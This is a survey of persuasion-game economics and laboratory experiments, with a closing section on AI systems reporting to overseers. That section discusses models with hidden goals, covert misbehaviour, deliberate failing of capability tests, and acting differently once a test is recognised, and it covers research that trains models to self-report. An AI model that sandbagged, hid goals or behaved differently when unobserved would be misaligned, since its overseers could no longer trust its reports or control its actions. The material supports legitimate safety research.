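The receiver does best when the sender can prove only that the state is certainly good. The sender then has to learn the truth to have any chance of persuading her. Escudé proves that this arrangement leads to full disclosure for every prior and every sender who gains from a higher belief, unless the prior already gives him his best payoff. No arrangement that makes weaker claims provable guarantees full disclosure in all these cases. In practice, the receiver could refuse to verify any claim short of certainty.

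This advice depends heavily on the sender being able to learn the truth at no cost. If even the best available test sometimes gives the wrong result, a judge who accepts only conclusive proof will acquit everyone.

### A quota for senders with imperfect tests

*Screening for Choice Sets* considers a receiver who doesn't know how accurate the sender's tests can be. She commits to a decision rule in advance, and the sender can then use any test up to his accuracy limit or pretend that his limit is lower.

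Suppose half of prosecutors can run a perfect test, and the other half can run only the forensic test from earlier, which is right 80 percent of the time. The judge would like each prosecutor to run his best test, and to convict whenever the result points to guilt. Under this policy, the perfect test leads to conviction 30 percent of the time and the forensic test 38 percent of the time. A prosecutor with the perfect test would therefore pretend to have only the forensic one.

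The judge can remove this temptation with a quota and a minimum standard. She announces that she will convict at most a fixed share of defendants, starting with the test results that make guilt most likely, and never when guilt is less likely than innocence. Suppose the quota is 30 percent. With the forensic test, she convicts in only 30 of the 38 cases that match, choosing among them at random, so a prosecutor with the perfect test gains nothing by hiding it. He reveals the truth, and she convicts all 30 guilty defendants.

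Compared with always acquitting, the judge gains 0.30 from the first prosecutor and about 0.08 from the second, for an average of 0.19. A quota of 38 percent would let her convict after every forensic match, but a prosecutor with the perfect test would use the extra 8 percentage points to get innocent defendants convicted, and her average gain would fall to 0.16. The higher quota is better only if fewer than about 21 percent of prosecutors have the perfect test. If the judge committed to nothing in advance, both prosecutors would make their results less informative until she was indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and she would gain nothing.

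The quota requires commitment, because the judge must acquit some defendants who match even though each is probably guilty. *Screening for Choice Sets* finds that such compromises are unavoidable when better tests would otherwise earn the sender less.

### Persuasion rules

In Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein's *A Study in the Pragmatics of Persuasion* (2006), the sender has evidence but can present only part of it. The receiver sets the rules by deciding in advance which evidence will persuade her, and she tries to make as few mistakes as possible.

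In one of their examples, five independent facts matter to a decision, and each is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. For instance, a candidate wants a job, and the employer wants to hire him if at least three of the facts are favourable. The candidate has time to prove only two of them.

There are 32 equally likely combinations of facts, and the candidate deserves the job in 16. If the employer accepts any two favourable facts, she hires every deserving candidate, but she also hires everyone with exactly two, so she is wrong in 10 of the 32 combinations.

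She can do better by dividing the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and accepting two favourable facts only if they come from the same group. A candidate with at least three favourable facts must have two in the same group, so she still hires everyone who deserves it. Of the 10 undeserving combinations with two favourable facts, only four have both in the same group: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. She therefore makes mistakes on 4 of the 32 combinations instead of 10, even though no fact is more informative than another.

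No rule makes fewer than four mistakes. Take any three facts, such as 1, 2 and 3. Anything a candidate with only these three favourable facts can show, some candidate with just two of them can show too. The employer must therefore either wrongly reject him or wrongly accept one of the three candidates with only two. There are 10 ways to choose three facts, and each pair of facts appears in three of them, so one wrongful acceptance can account for at most three of the 10 cases. She must therefore make at least 10/3 mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that some best rule involves no randomisation, so the minimum is a whole number and must be at least four.

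*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) studies a receiver who can check only one aspect of the case. Suppose a candidate has two skills, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the employer wants to hire him if the skills add up to at least 1. Her best rule is to hire him if he can show one skill of at least 2/3. She is then wrong one time in six. Two-thirds of her mistakes are hiring candidates whose other skill is too low, and the rest are rejecting candidates who are fairly good at both.

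### Why these rules need little commitment

The employer would follow either rule even without committing to it. In the second example, suppose every candidate shows his better skill. If that skill is v, the other is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and v. The probability that the two skills add up to at least 1 is 2 − 1/v when v is above one half, and it reaches 1/2 at v = 2/3. She therefore wants to hire candidates above 2/3 and reject those below it, as the rule requires.

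With five facts, candidates with at least two deserving combinations of favourable facts would show each accepted pair, compared with only one undeserving combination. For example, a candidate would show facts 1 and 2 if his favourable facts were 1, 2 and 4, or 1, 2 and 5. If a candidate shows one favourable fact from each group, the employer can infer that he has no accepted pair and doesn't deserve the job.

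Glazer and Rubinstein prove that for a yes-or-no decision, the receiver's best rule is always an equilibrium of the game without commitment. Roughly, if some group of accepted arguments brought in more undeserving candidates than deserving ones, the receiver could make fewer mistakes by rejecting those arguments. So under the best rule, there are enough deserving candidates to justify each accepted argument. In *Credibility and Determinism in a Game of Persuasion* (2011), Itai Sher extended the result to more than two actions, under a concavity condition on payoffs.

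Accepting any two favourable facts is also an equilibrium, though, because 16 of the 26 candidates who could show them deserve the job. The candidate would prefer this equilibrium, so the employer can still gain from setting the rules, because that determines which equilibrium they play. Once both expect the rule that is better for her, she has no reason to break it.

In *Evidence Games* (2017), Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry give a reason to expect the receiver to get her best outcome even if she announces nothing. Their receiver chooses an amount, such as a salary, and the sender always wants more. They assume that the sender can reveal all his evidence and does so whenever he would gain nothing by hiding some of it. The equilibrium outcome in their model is then the same as under the best rule the receiver could commit to.

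Suppose a quarter of professors have good evidence and are worth 90 to a university, a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30, and the rest have no evidence and are worth 60. The dean wants to pay each what he is worth. Professors with bad evidence hide it, so those who show no evidence are worth 50 on average, and she pays them 50. Promising to pay 60 to professors without evidence wouldn't help her, because those with bad evidence would hide it and get 60 too.

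The quota differs from these rules because the judge uses it to restrain a sender who designs his own tests, while Glazer and Rubinstein's candidate can only choose among existing facts.

### Limiting what the sender can learn

A receiver, or a regulator acting for her, might also limit the sender's information. Ichihashi (2019), in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, studies a designer who sets the most informative test that a sender with commitment may run. The sender can run that test or any less informative one. The receiver has two actions and breaks ties in the sender's favour.

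Such a cap can't help the receiver if the sender always wants approval. Ichihashi shows that whenever the receiver gains from the information, the sender must get at least as much as he would by making the decision himself without any information. If he got less, he would want to reverse one of the recommendations, for example by turning some rejections into approvals. He could do this by blurring the test slightly, because a receiver who gains from the information strictly prefers to approve when approval is recommended, and would still do so after a small change. A sender who always wants approval would approve every time if he decided himself, and a receiver who uses her information never gives him that much, because she sometimes rejects. Ichihashi also finds that a cap can't help when there are only two states, however many actions the receiver has.

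A cap can help the receiver if the sender sometimes wants rejection. Suppose a drug is equally likely to be effective, useless or harmful. The regulator gains 1 from approving an effective drug and loses 1 from approving either of the others. The company gains 1 from approval of an effective or useless drug and loses 1 from approval of a harmful one. With no cap, the company recommends effective and useless drugs. Its expected payoff is 2/3, and the regulator's is 0.

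Now suppose the company may test only whether the drug is effective. As in the earlier cheap-talk example, knowing less removes its reason to recommend ineffective drugs, so it reports the result honestly and both sides get 1/3.

To find the best cap for the receiver, Ichihashi imagines a game with the roles reversed, in which the receiver designs the test and the sender makes the decision. If the receiver would do better in this game than in the original, the test she would choose in it is also the best cap. Otherwise, she gains nothing from a cap.

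Another of his examples could describe an online seller that learns how much products are worth to consumers. The value of buying, compared with not buying, is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 2. The seller earns 2 from each sale and also cares about the consumer's payoff, so it wants a sale whenever the value is above −2. With no cap, it recommends all such products, and the consumer gains nothing on average. If a regulator allows the seller to learn only whether the value is above −1, products below that cutoff have an average value of −2, and the seller is just willing to advise against them. The consumer's expected gain is then 0.3, compared with 0.4 under full information, and the seller's payoff falls only from 1.6 to 1.5. In this example, no other cutoff gives them a higher combined payoff.

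## What people do in laboratory persuasion games

These models assume that senders and receivers never miscalculate and that each correctly anticipates what the other will do. Economists have tested these assumptions mostly in laboratories. Nguyen (2017) points out in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory* that outside a laboratory, a researcher can't see how much private information people have, what evidence the persuader could have produced, or what either side wants.

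### Three balls in an urn

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego turned the prosecutor's case into a guessing game. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and one is drawn at random. The receiver earns $2 if she guesses its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red. Red corresponds to guilt, so the prior is 1/3 and the threshold is 1/2. A sender with full commitment could get the receiver to guess red two-thirds of the time.

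The sender first announces an information structure, using a slider for each ball colour to set how often he will send the message "red", "blue" or nothing. He then sees the ball and can secretly revise his plan. The receiver sees the original announcement and says how she would respond to each message. The message follows the announcement with a probability, called the sender's credibility, of 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the treatment. Otherwise it follows the revised plan.

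In half the treatments, the sender can send any message. In the other half, the software stops him from sending "red" about a blue ball or "blue" about a red one, but he may always send an empty message. The subjects were 384 undergraduates at New York University. Each took part in one treatment and played the same role for 25 rounds, with partners changing at random. Fréchette and colleagues analysed the last ten rounds, after the subjects had time to learn.

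The theory predicts that commitment makes the sender's messages more informative if he can lie and less informative if he can't. When he can lie, the critical credibility is 1/2, so at 20 percent the receiver should ignore him and always guess blue. At 80 or 100 percent, the sender should get his two-thirds.

If the sender can't lie, commitment makes his messages less informative. Without commitment, he proves that the ball is red whenever it is, so the receiver treats an empty message as a sign of blue. If he can commit, he can promise to send an empty message about every red ball and half of the blue ones, which makes the empty message just persuasive enough. But if he can revise his message after seeing the ball, he would rather prove that a red ball is red and send an empty message about any blue one. If credibility is below 2/3, these revisions make empty messages about blue balls too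 common, and the plan fails.

Fréchette and colleagues measure the information sent by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a receiver using Bayes' rule would make. It is 1 if she would always be right, 0 if her guess would not depend on the colour, and 1/2 under the best plan for a sender with full commitment. The average results were:

| Credibility | Cannot lie: predicted | Cannot lie: observed | Can lie: predicted | Can lie: observed |
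|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The observed correlations in both columns move in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. As credibility rises from 20 to 100 percent, the correlation rises by 68 percent of the predicted amount when senders can lie and falls by only 26 percent of the predicted amount when they can't. The theory also predicts the same outcome under both rules when there is full commitment, but the observed correlations were 0.77 and 0.34.

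Senders understood how revising their plans could help them. At 80 percent credibility, when senders could lie, the average correlation fell from 0.43 in their announced plans to almost zero in their revised plans. When they couldn't lie, it rose from 0.83 to 0.99, because they revealed the red balls they had promised to hide.

Receivers also took credibility into account. With full commitment, how convincing the announced plan was strongly affected how often they guessed red, but at 20 percent commitment it had little effect.

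### Senders who don't use their commitment

Senders differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Fréchette and colleagues sorted the strategies at 80 percent credibility into four groups for each rule. When senders could lie, 46 percent of strategies were close to the predicted one. Another 30 percent amounted to sending "red" whatever the ball's color, both in the announcement and in the revision. These senders wasted their ability to commit, because the receiver could see from the announcement that the message carried no information.

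When senders couldn't lie, 23 percent of strategies were close to the prediction. In another 33 percent, senders announced that they would prove a ball was red whenever it was and send nothing when it was blue, which is what a sender without commitment would do. The remaining strategies also revealed nearly everything.

Fréchette and colleagues call it "commitment blindness" when a sender who can commit behaves as if he couldn't. This makes messages less informative when senders can lie and more informative when they can't, so it can explain both deviations from the theory. A dislike of lying can't explain both, because it would make messages more informative in either case.

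They also estimated a model in which subjects make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often. It gives correlations of 0.72 and 0.41 under full commitment, and the difference between them is over 70 percent of the observed gap between the two rules. However, the model takes the typical strategies in each treatment from the data it is meant to explain, so a good fit supports the explanation only modestly. Fréchette and colleagues can't tell whether these senders misunderstood commitment, expected receivers to ignore it or found the first stage too complicated.

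The claim that senders who can lie say too little also depends on how we measure information. A message that raises the probability of red from 1/3 to 0.49 adds nothing to the correlation, because a rational receiver would still guess blue. Another measure is the receiver's average belief that the ball is red when it is red, minus the same average when it is blue. Under full commitment with lying allowed, this difference was 0.30, slightly more than the predicted 0.25. So these senders revealed enough information on average, but many of them revealed it in amounts that couldn't change a guess.

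### How much proof receivers want

The theory assumes that the receiver approves as soon as her belief reaches the threshold. Fréchette and colleagues tested this most closely in an additional treatment with 70 subjects, full commitment and only two messages, "red" and "blue". Receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the correct probability of red was above 1/2, and 11 percent of the time when it was below.

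The wording of the message also affected receivers' guesses, although it shouldn't have. When the probability of red was at least 1/2, receivers guessed red 62 percent of the time after "red" but 38 percent of the time after "blue". A few sometimes guessed blue even when the message proved that the ball was red.

Most receivers were more consistent than these averages suggest. For each one, Fréchette and colleagues found the threshold that explained as many of her guesses as possible. Almost half guessed in line with a single threshold every time, and 89 percent did so more than 80 percent of the time. About a third had thresholds within 10 percentage points of those the researchers would have estimated for a perfectly rational receiver. Some of the others wanted too much proof, and some wanted too little.

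A sender facing these receivers is therefore much like the prosecutor who doesn't know which judge he will get. If his message raises the probability of red to exactly 1/2, many receivers will guess blue. Fréchette and colleagues calculate that the sender's best plan against typical receivers would have a correlation of 0.60 when he can lie and 0.75 when he can't. He would raise the probability of red to about 0.57 and send the persuasive message in 58 percent of rounds when he can lie, and raise it to about 0.71 and send the message in 47 percent of rounds when he can't. In theory, a probability of 0.50 would be enough, and he could send the message in 67 percent of rounds.

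The main idea of Bayesian persuasion still holds, since senders did best by mixing some blue balls in with the red ones, less well by revealing everything, and worst by revealing nothing. But the argument that ties don't matter is much weaker in practice, because real receivers switched from no to yes gradually.

Mistakes near the threshold also cost the receiver little. At a probability of 0.5, both guesses earn her $1 on average, and at 0.57 the wrong guess costs her only about 29 cents. Her hesitation there may reflect weak incentives as much as a demand for stronger proof. Guessing blue when the message proves red is harder to explain this way, because it costs her the full $2.

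### A stricter receiver

In another treatment, with 72 subjects and full commitment, Fréchette and colleagues raised the receiver's threshold to 3/4 by paying her $2 for a correct guess of blue and 67 cents for a correct guess of red. They paid the sender $3 instead of $2 for a guess of red, so that his expected earnings in equilibrium stayed the same.

When the receiver is harder to persuade, theory predicts that the sender should call only one in six blue balls red, instead of one in two. The difference between the receiver's average belief when the ball is red and when it is blue should then rise from 0.25 to 0.63, but in the experiment it rose from 0.30 to 0.42. Many senders came close to the best plan, but a smaller group used one that would have persuaded the more lenient receiver but not this one.

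The sender's task was equally complicated in both treatments, so complexity can't explain the change between them. Stricter receivers got more information, as the theory predicts, though much less than predicted.

### Is silence bad news?

Unravelling depends on the receiver assuming the worst when the sender says nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

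The senders' silence was a sensible response to how receivers behaved. How much senders withheld was closely related to what they said they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were correct on average. In the earlier example of a seller whose product has a quality from 1 to 4, suppose the buyer orders 2.2 units when the seller stays silent. Sellers with a quality of 1 or 2 then gain from silence, so the average quality of silent sellers is only 1.5. The buyer therefore orders too much, and the chain of disclosures stops after qualities 4 and 3.

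The results of the urn game are more favourable, with a correlation of 0.90 when senders can't lie and have little commitment. But the game is an easy test of scepticism. A naive receiver who learns nothing from an empty message still thinks that the probability of red is 1/3, so she guesses blue, just as a sceptical one does. The sender therefore has to prove that the ball is red to get either receiver to guess red. If two of the three balls were red, a naive receiver would guess red after an empty message, and a sender who had seen a blue ball could gain by staying silent.

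Being naive about a sender's silence is therefore dangerous mainly for a receiver who would approve by default, since one who would reject by default still rejects when the sender says nothing.

### Weak responses to credibility

In *Costly verification and commitment in persuasion*, Zhou (2023) studied senders who are only partly bound by their announced plans when verification is costly. Making verification easier considerably increased the information conveyed when commitment was low but had little effect when it was high, both as theory predicts. However, receivers responded less to the level of commitment than they should have, while senders generally anticipated how receivers would behave and responded as well as they could.

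Zhou finds the receivers' behaviour consistent with two known errors: base-rate neglect, which is giving too little weight to the prior, and conservatism, which is changing one's mind too little in response to evidence.

We can see how each error would work in the urn game. Suppose the sender announces that he will always tell the truth, but he can lie when he revises his plan, and the receiver sees "red":

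| Receiver | Belief in red at 20% credibility | Belief in red at 80% credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Bayes' rule | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Ignores the prior | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Moves only 40% of the way from the prior | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The first receiver guesses blue when credibility is low and red when it is high. The second guesses red in both cases because she forgets that most balls are blue. The third guesses blue in both cases because the evidence never shifts her belief enough. A sender would much rather face the second receiver than the third, although neither changes her guess when credibility changes.

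These findings fit those of Fréchette and colleagues, whose receivers responded to credibility in the right direction but weren't fully Bayesian. However, the findings cast doubt on the sharp collapse the theory predicts at the critical credibility. If receivers make errors of different kinds and sizes, some will stop listening above that point and others will keep trusting the sender below it.

In older experiments on cheap talk, people did keep trusting senders. Fréchette and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang in which senders revealed more than the theory predicts and receivers believed them too readily. In the urn game, when lying was allowed and credibility was 20 percent, every receiver whose threshold differed from the rational one also erred towards believing the sender.

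Making reports more detailed can discourage lying too, but only up to a point. Zhou's Purdue University dissertation, *Essays in Strategic Communication and Information Design*, includes two chapters written with Collin Raymond on cheap talk in which the sender must also report details that don't affect anyone's payoff. In theory, this requirement makes people with limited memory misrepresent less. In the experiment, too much complexity reversed the gain, and subjects were willing to pay to avoid the complexity.

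### Other tests of the prosecutor's problem

Receivers did much better in Nguyen's experiment. Senders used a computer to put coloured cards into coloured envelopes, and one of the filled envelopes was drawn at random. The receiver saw the envelope's colour and guessed the colour of the card inside. Lu (2017), in *Discussion of "Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory"*, reports that receivers guessed optimally more than 90 percent of the time. Many senders also chose the best strategy for themselves given how receivers behaved, which was to reveal part of the information.

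The difference may arise partly because cards in envelopes are easier to reason about than probabilities on a slider. Senders also chose from a small set of ready-made strategies. A rational receiver may therefore be a better assumption when the evidence comes as simple counts.

Fréchette and colleagues describe two further tests. In a very simple version of the game by Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov, senders' strategies were close to equilibrium on average, and senders gained more at the receivers' expense by designing information than by offering money. Au and Li let senders choose the receiver's posterior directly, so she didn't need to apply Bayes' rule. The results still departed from the standard theory, so errors in updating can't be the only problem. Receivers may also resent a plan that leaves them no better off. Au and Li's model includes such reciprocity, meaning that people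 may reward fair treatment and punish unfair treatment.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports on a game that resembles drug approval, in which a researcher wants an evaluator's approval and can use private information to select a favourable sample. In the experiment, researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but evaluators deviated significantly from it. Most of the predicted effects of changing the conditions still appeared.

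In most of these experiments, receivers deviated from the theory more than senders did. But in the urn game, senders were the main cause of the gap between the two rules, perhaps because they had to design a complete information structure with sliders.

### Where play settles

These experiments provide limited evidence about how people choose among equilibria. With two states and no commitment, full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome when the sender can't lie. The correlation of 0.90 therefore shows that people can find the single equilibrium, but not which one they would choose if there were several. Fréchette and colleagues also assume that a sender who has seen a red ball tells the truth when he is indifferent, which leaves one predicted correlation in each treatment.

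A direct test would need more states, as in the earlier example with degrees of guilt. Subjects in that game would have to settle on which statements lead to a conviction, while subjects in the urn game have no such choice.

The urn game shows how often senders reach their own optimum when nothing in the theory prevents it. If they can't lie but can commit, the average correlation of 0.77 is about halfway between the sender's optimum and full disclosure. At 80 percent credibility, where we can see the separate groups, about three-quarters of strategies are close to full disclosure and the rest are close to the optimum, so an average between the two describes few senders. If senders can lie, nearly half of strategies are close to the optimum and almost a third reveal nothing.

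A receiver who can influence the rules therefore has more reason to want a ban on false statements than the theory suggests. With full commitment, the ban should not affect how well the receiver's guesses match the ball. But the correlation between receivers' actual guesses and the ball was 0.68 with the ban and 0.22 without it.

### Students, small stakes and known odds

Subjects in the urn game earned $36.55 on average for a session of about 100 minutes, including $10 for showing up. With rational receivers, a sender's best plan would have earned only 67 cents more per round than full disclosure. A drug company with a lot to gain would probably hire people who understand commitment, so commitment blindness may be rarer among professional senders. It is less clear that higher stakes would make receivers better at applying Bayes' rule.

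The subjects also knew the odds exactly, because they could count the balls and the receiver could see the probabilities the sender had announced. A judge or a regulator has to estimate the prior and may disagree with the sender about it. She may also have to work out how the evidence was produced, and no software guarantees that the sender will keep his word. Base-rate neglect could be worse when nobody states the base rate. Mensch notes that the analyst in these tests also knows what the sender wants, which is often unknown outside the laboratory.

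Random rematching kept senders from building a reputation, and feedback after every round gave receivers plenty of practice. In many real decisions, by contrast, the sender is well known and the receiver seldom learns whether she was right. The receivers studied by Jin and colleagues needed repeated feedback to become sceptical enough, so people who decide only once may be more trusting than experienced subjects.

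Evidence suggests that unravelling can fail in real markets too, not just among students playing for a few dollars. Fréchette and colleagues cite Alan Mathios's study of nutrition labels and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie's study of restaurant hygiene grades. In both, some sellers didn't disclose information that they could have disclosed voluntarily.

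## AI systems that report to overseers

An AI system may need an overseer's approval before it spends a company's money or changes its software, and the overseer often relies on the system's own report. If she can only approve or block the action, this is a persuasion game with two actions. The overseer is the receiver, and the state is whether the AI's proposed action is safe.

Suppose 80 percent of the actions a system proposes are safe, the system always wants approval, and the overseer approves an action only if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.9. Without further information, she blocks everything. This example applies the theorems to hypothetical numbers and is not a finding about any real system.

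### Which game is it?

The outcome depends on what ties the report to the truth. If we count 1 for each safe action she approves and −9 for each unsafe one, as her threshold implies, the sender's best equilibrium in each game is:

| What binds the report | Actions approved | Unsafe actions approved | Overseer's gain per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (cheap talk) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The system can withhold proof but not fake it | 80% | 0 | 80 |
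| The sender commits to a reporting rule | 89% | 44% | 0 |

The second row assumes that the system knows whether each action is safe and can prove it. In the third row, the overseer approves all 80 safe actions and almost 9 of the 20 unsafe ones, and the harm from the approved unsafe actions cancels the benefit of the safe ones.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that advice from language models should be modeled as cheap talk, because a language model writes its advice after seeing the relevant facts and can't commit to a reporting policy that outsiders could verify. An unchecked "this is safe" is cheap talk in this sense. In the example, the system would write it about every action, so the overseer should ignore it.

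Training with human feedback rewards a model for answers people rate highly. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that this training shapes the model's words to produce favourable beliefs, so Bayesian persuasion describes such models better than meaningless talk does.

The two papers disagree partly because the sender is a developer in one and a deployed system in the other. The developer chooses the training before any case arises, while the system writes each report after seeing the case. But training alone doesn't amount to commitment in Kamenica and Gentzkow's sense, because the overseer must also know what reporting rule it produced. If she doesn't, she has no more reason to believe the report than if the sender had made no commitment.

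Designers may run into the same problem when they train systems to communicate with each other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that if training ends with an unused message channel, it may have converged correctly to an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores all messages. In that case, a larger channel wouldn't help. The designers would need a way to select a different equilibrium, but if the sender always wants approval, as in the example, no equilibrium has a better outcome.

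### Evidence the system can't fake

A log that the system can't edit is a verifiable message, and so is a test result that the overseer can reproduce. The system may still choose which of them to show. A log rarely proves that an action is safe, though. It may prove that the software passed certain tests, but not that the software has no other faults.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study evidence of this kind for AI agents whose preferences and capabilities are unknown. An agent can withhold a certificate, for example by failing a test on purpose, but can't fake one. A more capable agent can therefore pass as a less capable one, but not the reverse.

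An overseer may want proof that a system lacks a dangerous ability, such as writing working malware, before she approves it. A harmless system can't give her that proof, because a dangerous one could deliberately fail all the same tests. Unravelling works only if senders in good states have proof that senders in bad states lack, and here only the dangerous system can prove which kind it is, by writing working malware.

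Bergemann and colleagues also consider an overseer who commits in advance to how much freedom she will give an agent for each test result. In their simple model, she wants the agent's action to match the state, while the agent may prefer a higher or lower action. If more capable agents are less biased, she does as well as if she knew each agent's capability and bias. If more capable agents are more biased, she gains nothing by asking them to reveal their capability, and she can do no better than to permit every agent the same set of actions.

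An AI's ability to disclose information can even hurt the party it serves. In an example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), an AI knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can reveal this publicly. If the defender is strong, the AI has to reveal it, because an attacker would interpret silence as weakness and launch a major attack. Since the AI then stays silent only when the defender is weak, the attacker can correctly infer weakness from silence. On average, the defender is worse off than with no AI, unless the AI can commit in advance to staying silent.

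Evidence is also useful only if the overseer takes it in. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), someone supervising an AI agent has a massive amount of relevant material to review, and current oversight tools are poorly designed. If the overseer relies on the system's own summary of a long log without checking it against the log, the summary is cheap talk.

### Training as commitment

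*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats deploying a model as a form of commitment. A developer who fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, also fixes how the model will continue any conversation. On this view, the developer is the sender. In the example, a developer who cared only about approvals would train the system to report 56 percent of unsafe actions and describe all other actions as safe.

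Even when the weights are fixed, the overseer doesn't know the system's reporting rule, but she can estimate it by planting unsafe actions and counting how many the system reports. If it reports six out of six, she can be fairly sure that it reports more than 56 percent of such cases, since a system with a rate of 56 percent or lower would report all six at most about 3 percent of the time. It is harder to make the planted cases indistinguishable from real ones, and a system that recognises a test could follow one rule during testing and another afterwards.

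The critical credibility in the example is also 0.56. As with the prosecutor, only credibility in the bad state matters, which here means the share of unsafe actions that the system reports. If it always reports safe actions as safe, the overseer's position is:

| Unsafe actions the system reports | Probability of safety after a clean report | Actions approved | Overseer's gain per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
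| None | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| 56% | 0.90 | 89% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.95 | 84% | 44 |
| 96% | 0.99 | 81% | 73 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 80% | 80 |

A system that reports half of its unsafe actions is no more useful to this overseer than one that reports none. A developer who wants approvals therefore has a strong reason to raise the reporting rate to 56 percent but no reason to go higher, because any further increase lowers the approval rate.

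*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to avoid the need for prior commitment by having a language model state its information structure during the conversation. In theory, unless a rational listener can check this statement, she has no reason to believe it, and it is only another cheap-talk message.

### Many decisions and several systems

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a committed AI sender and a human who guesses the answers to several yes-or-no questions. The human gets a point for each correct guess, and the AI gets a point each time the human guesses yes. If the answers are independent, the AI's best plan gives the human no gain over guessing from the prior, just as with a single decision.

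If the answers are correlated, she may gain, because each message affects all her guesses at once and the AI can't always leave her indifferent about each one. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the AI's best plan can remove at most half of the errors she would otherwise make. Her score and the AI's together can't exceed the number of questions plus the expected number of true yeses. The AI can secure a large part of this total by showing her the true list of answers beside a randomly drawn list, without revealing which is which, and this limits what is left for her. In their example with six questions, her score rises by about 26 percent.

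Collina and colleagues ask whether a user can do better by consulting several AI systems with different biases. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the systems' payoffs is close to the user's own. For example, a doctor might consult models sponsored by rival drug companies. Each model prefers good treatments but also favours its sponsor's drug, and these biases cancel out on average. If a perfectly aligned model could teach the doctor the best action, she also learns it in every equilibrium with the biased models.

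An overseer might meet this condition by pairing a system biased towards approval with one equally biased towards blocking. Consulting several systems whose payoffs all favour approval in every state wouldn't help, because any average of those payoffs also favours approval in every state.

### Models trained to report their own misconduct

Some researchers have started to train the reporting rule directly. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. Each exchange contains a factual question, the model's correct or incorrect answer, and a truthful statement of whether that answer was right. They then gave the model longer tasks with a goal it was told to keep secret. In one task, it had to book conference flights while secretly choosing a single airline, even though that airline's flights were far more expensive.

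When asked afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden goal, while the retrained one almost always admitted it. Retraining raised the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals admitted with the share of admissions that were true, from 0 to 0.98. The retrained model made false admissions in at most 1 percent of cases, so this score implies that it admitted roughly 96 percent of hidden goals. If the system in the example reported unsafe actions at that rate, a clean report would raise the probability of safety to 0.99.

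The training changed what the model reported but had no significant effect on how often it achieved its hidden goal. This is close to what commitment means in the theory. The effect on reporting was much weaker when the model learned to admit only errors that the researchers had written into the conversation, rather than its own. The training also made the model worse at following system instructions that conflicted with a user's request, which it did 61 percent of the time instead of 72.

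Li and colleagues note that their instructions may have given the model only a weak reason to hide its goal. The results also may not extend to goals a model acquires in training, which it might not be able to describe.

In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave. They used about 400 pairs of example runs per model and tested the agents in 15 new environments. The share of runs in which an agent completed its covert task undetected fell from 56 to 6 percent for GPT-4.1, from 33 to 14 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and from 41 to 9 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. False reports were close to zero. The training also generalized to cases where agents misbehaved without being instructed to.

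If the agents succeeded as often as before, these figures imply that they reported about 89, 58 and 78 percent of their successful covert actions. A clean report convinces the overseer in the example only if the agent reports at least 56 percent of such actions, so one from GPT-4.1 mini would only just convince her, and she would gain very little from it.

Lee and colleagues also describe OpenAI's 2025 work on "confessions", which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to confess after the fact. The reward for the confession is independent of the reward for the main answer. In the theory's terms, this removes the sender's stake in the receiver's decision during training. The stake could return when the system is in use if a confession leads an overseer to block something the system was trained to complete.

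Some false reports are errors rather than strategic choices. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behaviour. It detected all seven behaviours they had implanted. An earlier method missed some of them and consistently reported behaviours that weren't there. The add-on made such false reports about half as often. An overseer who knows how common these errors are can allow for them, as she would with an imperfect forensic test.

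### Language models in persuasion games

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one language model try to raise another's support for a claim, measured on a seven-point scale, in 475 cases drawn from debates and similar material. With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 raised support by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 points with one message and 0.62 over three rounds. Reinforcement learning increased a much smaller sender's three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

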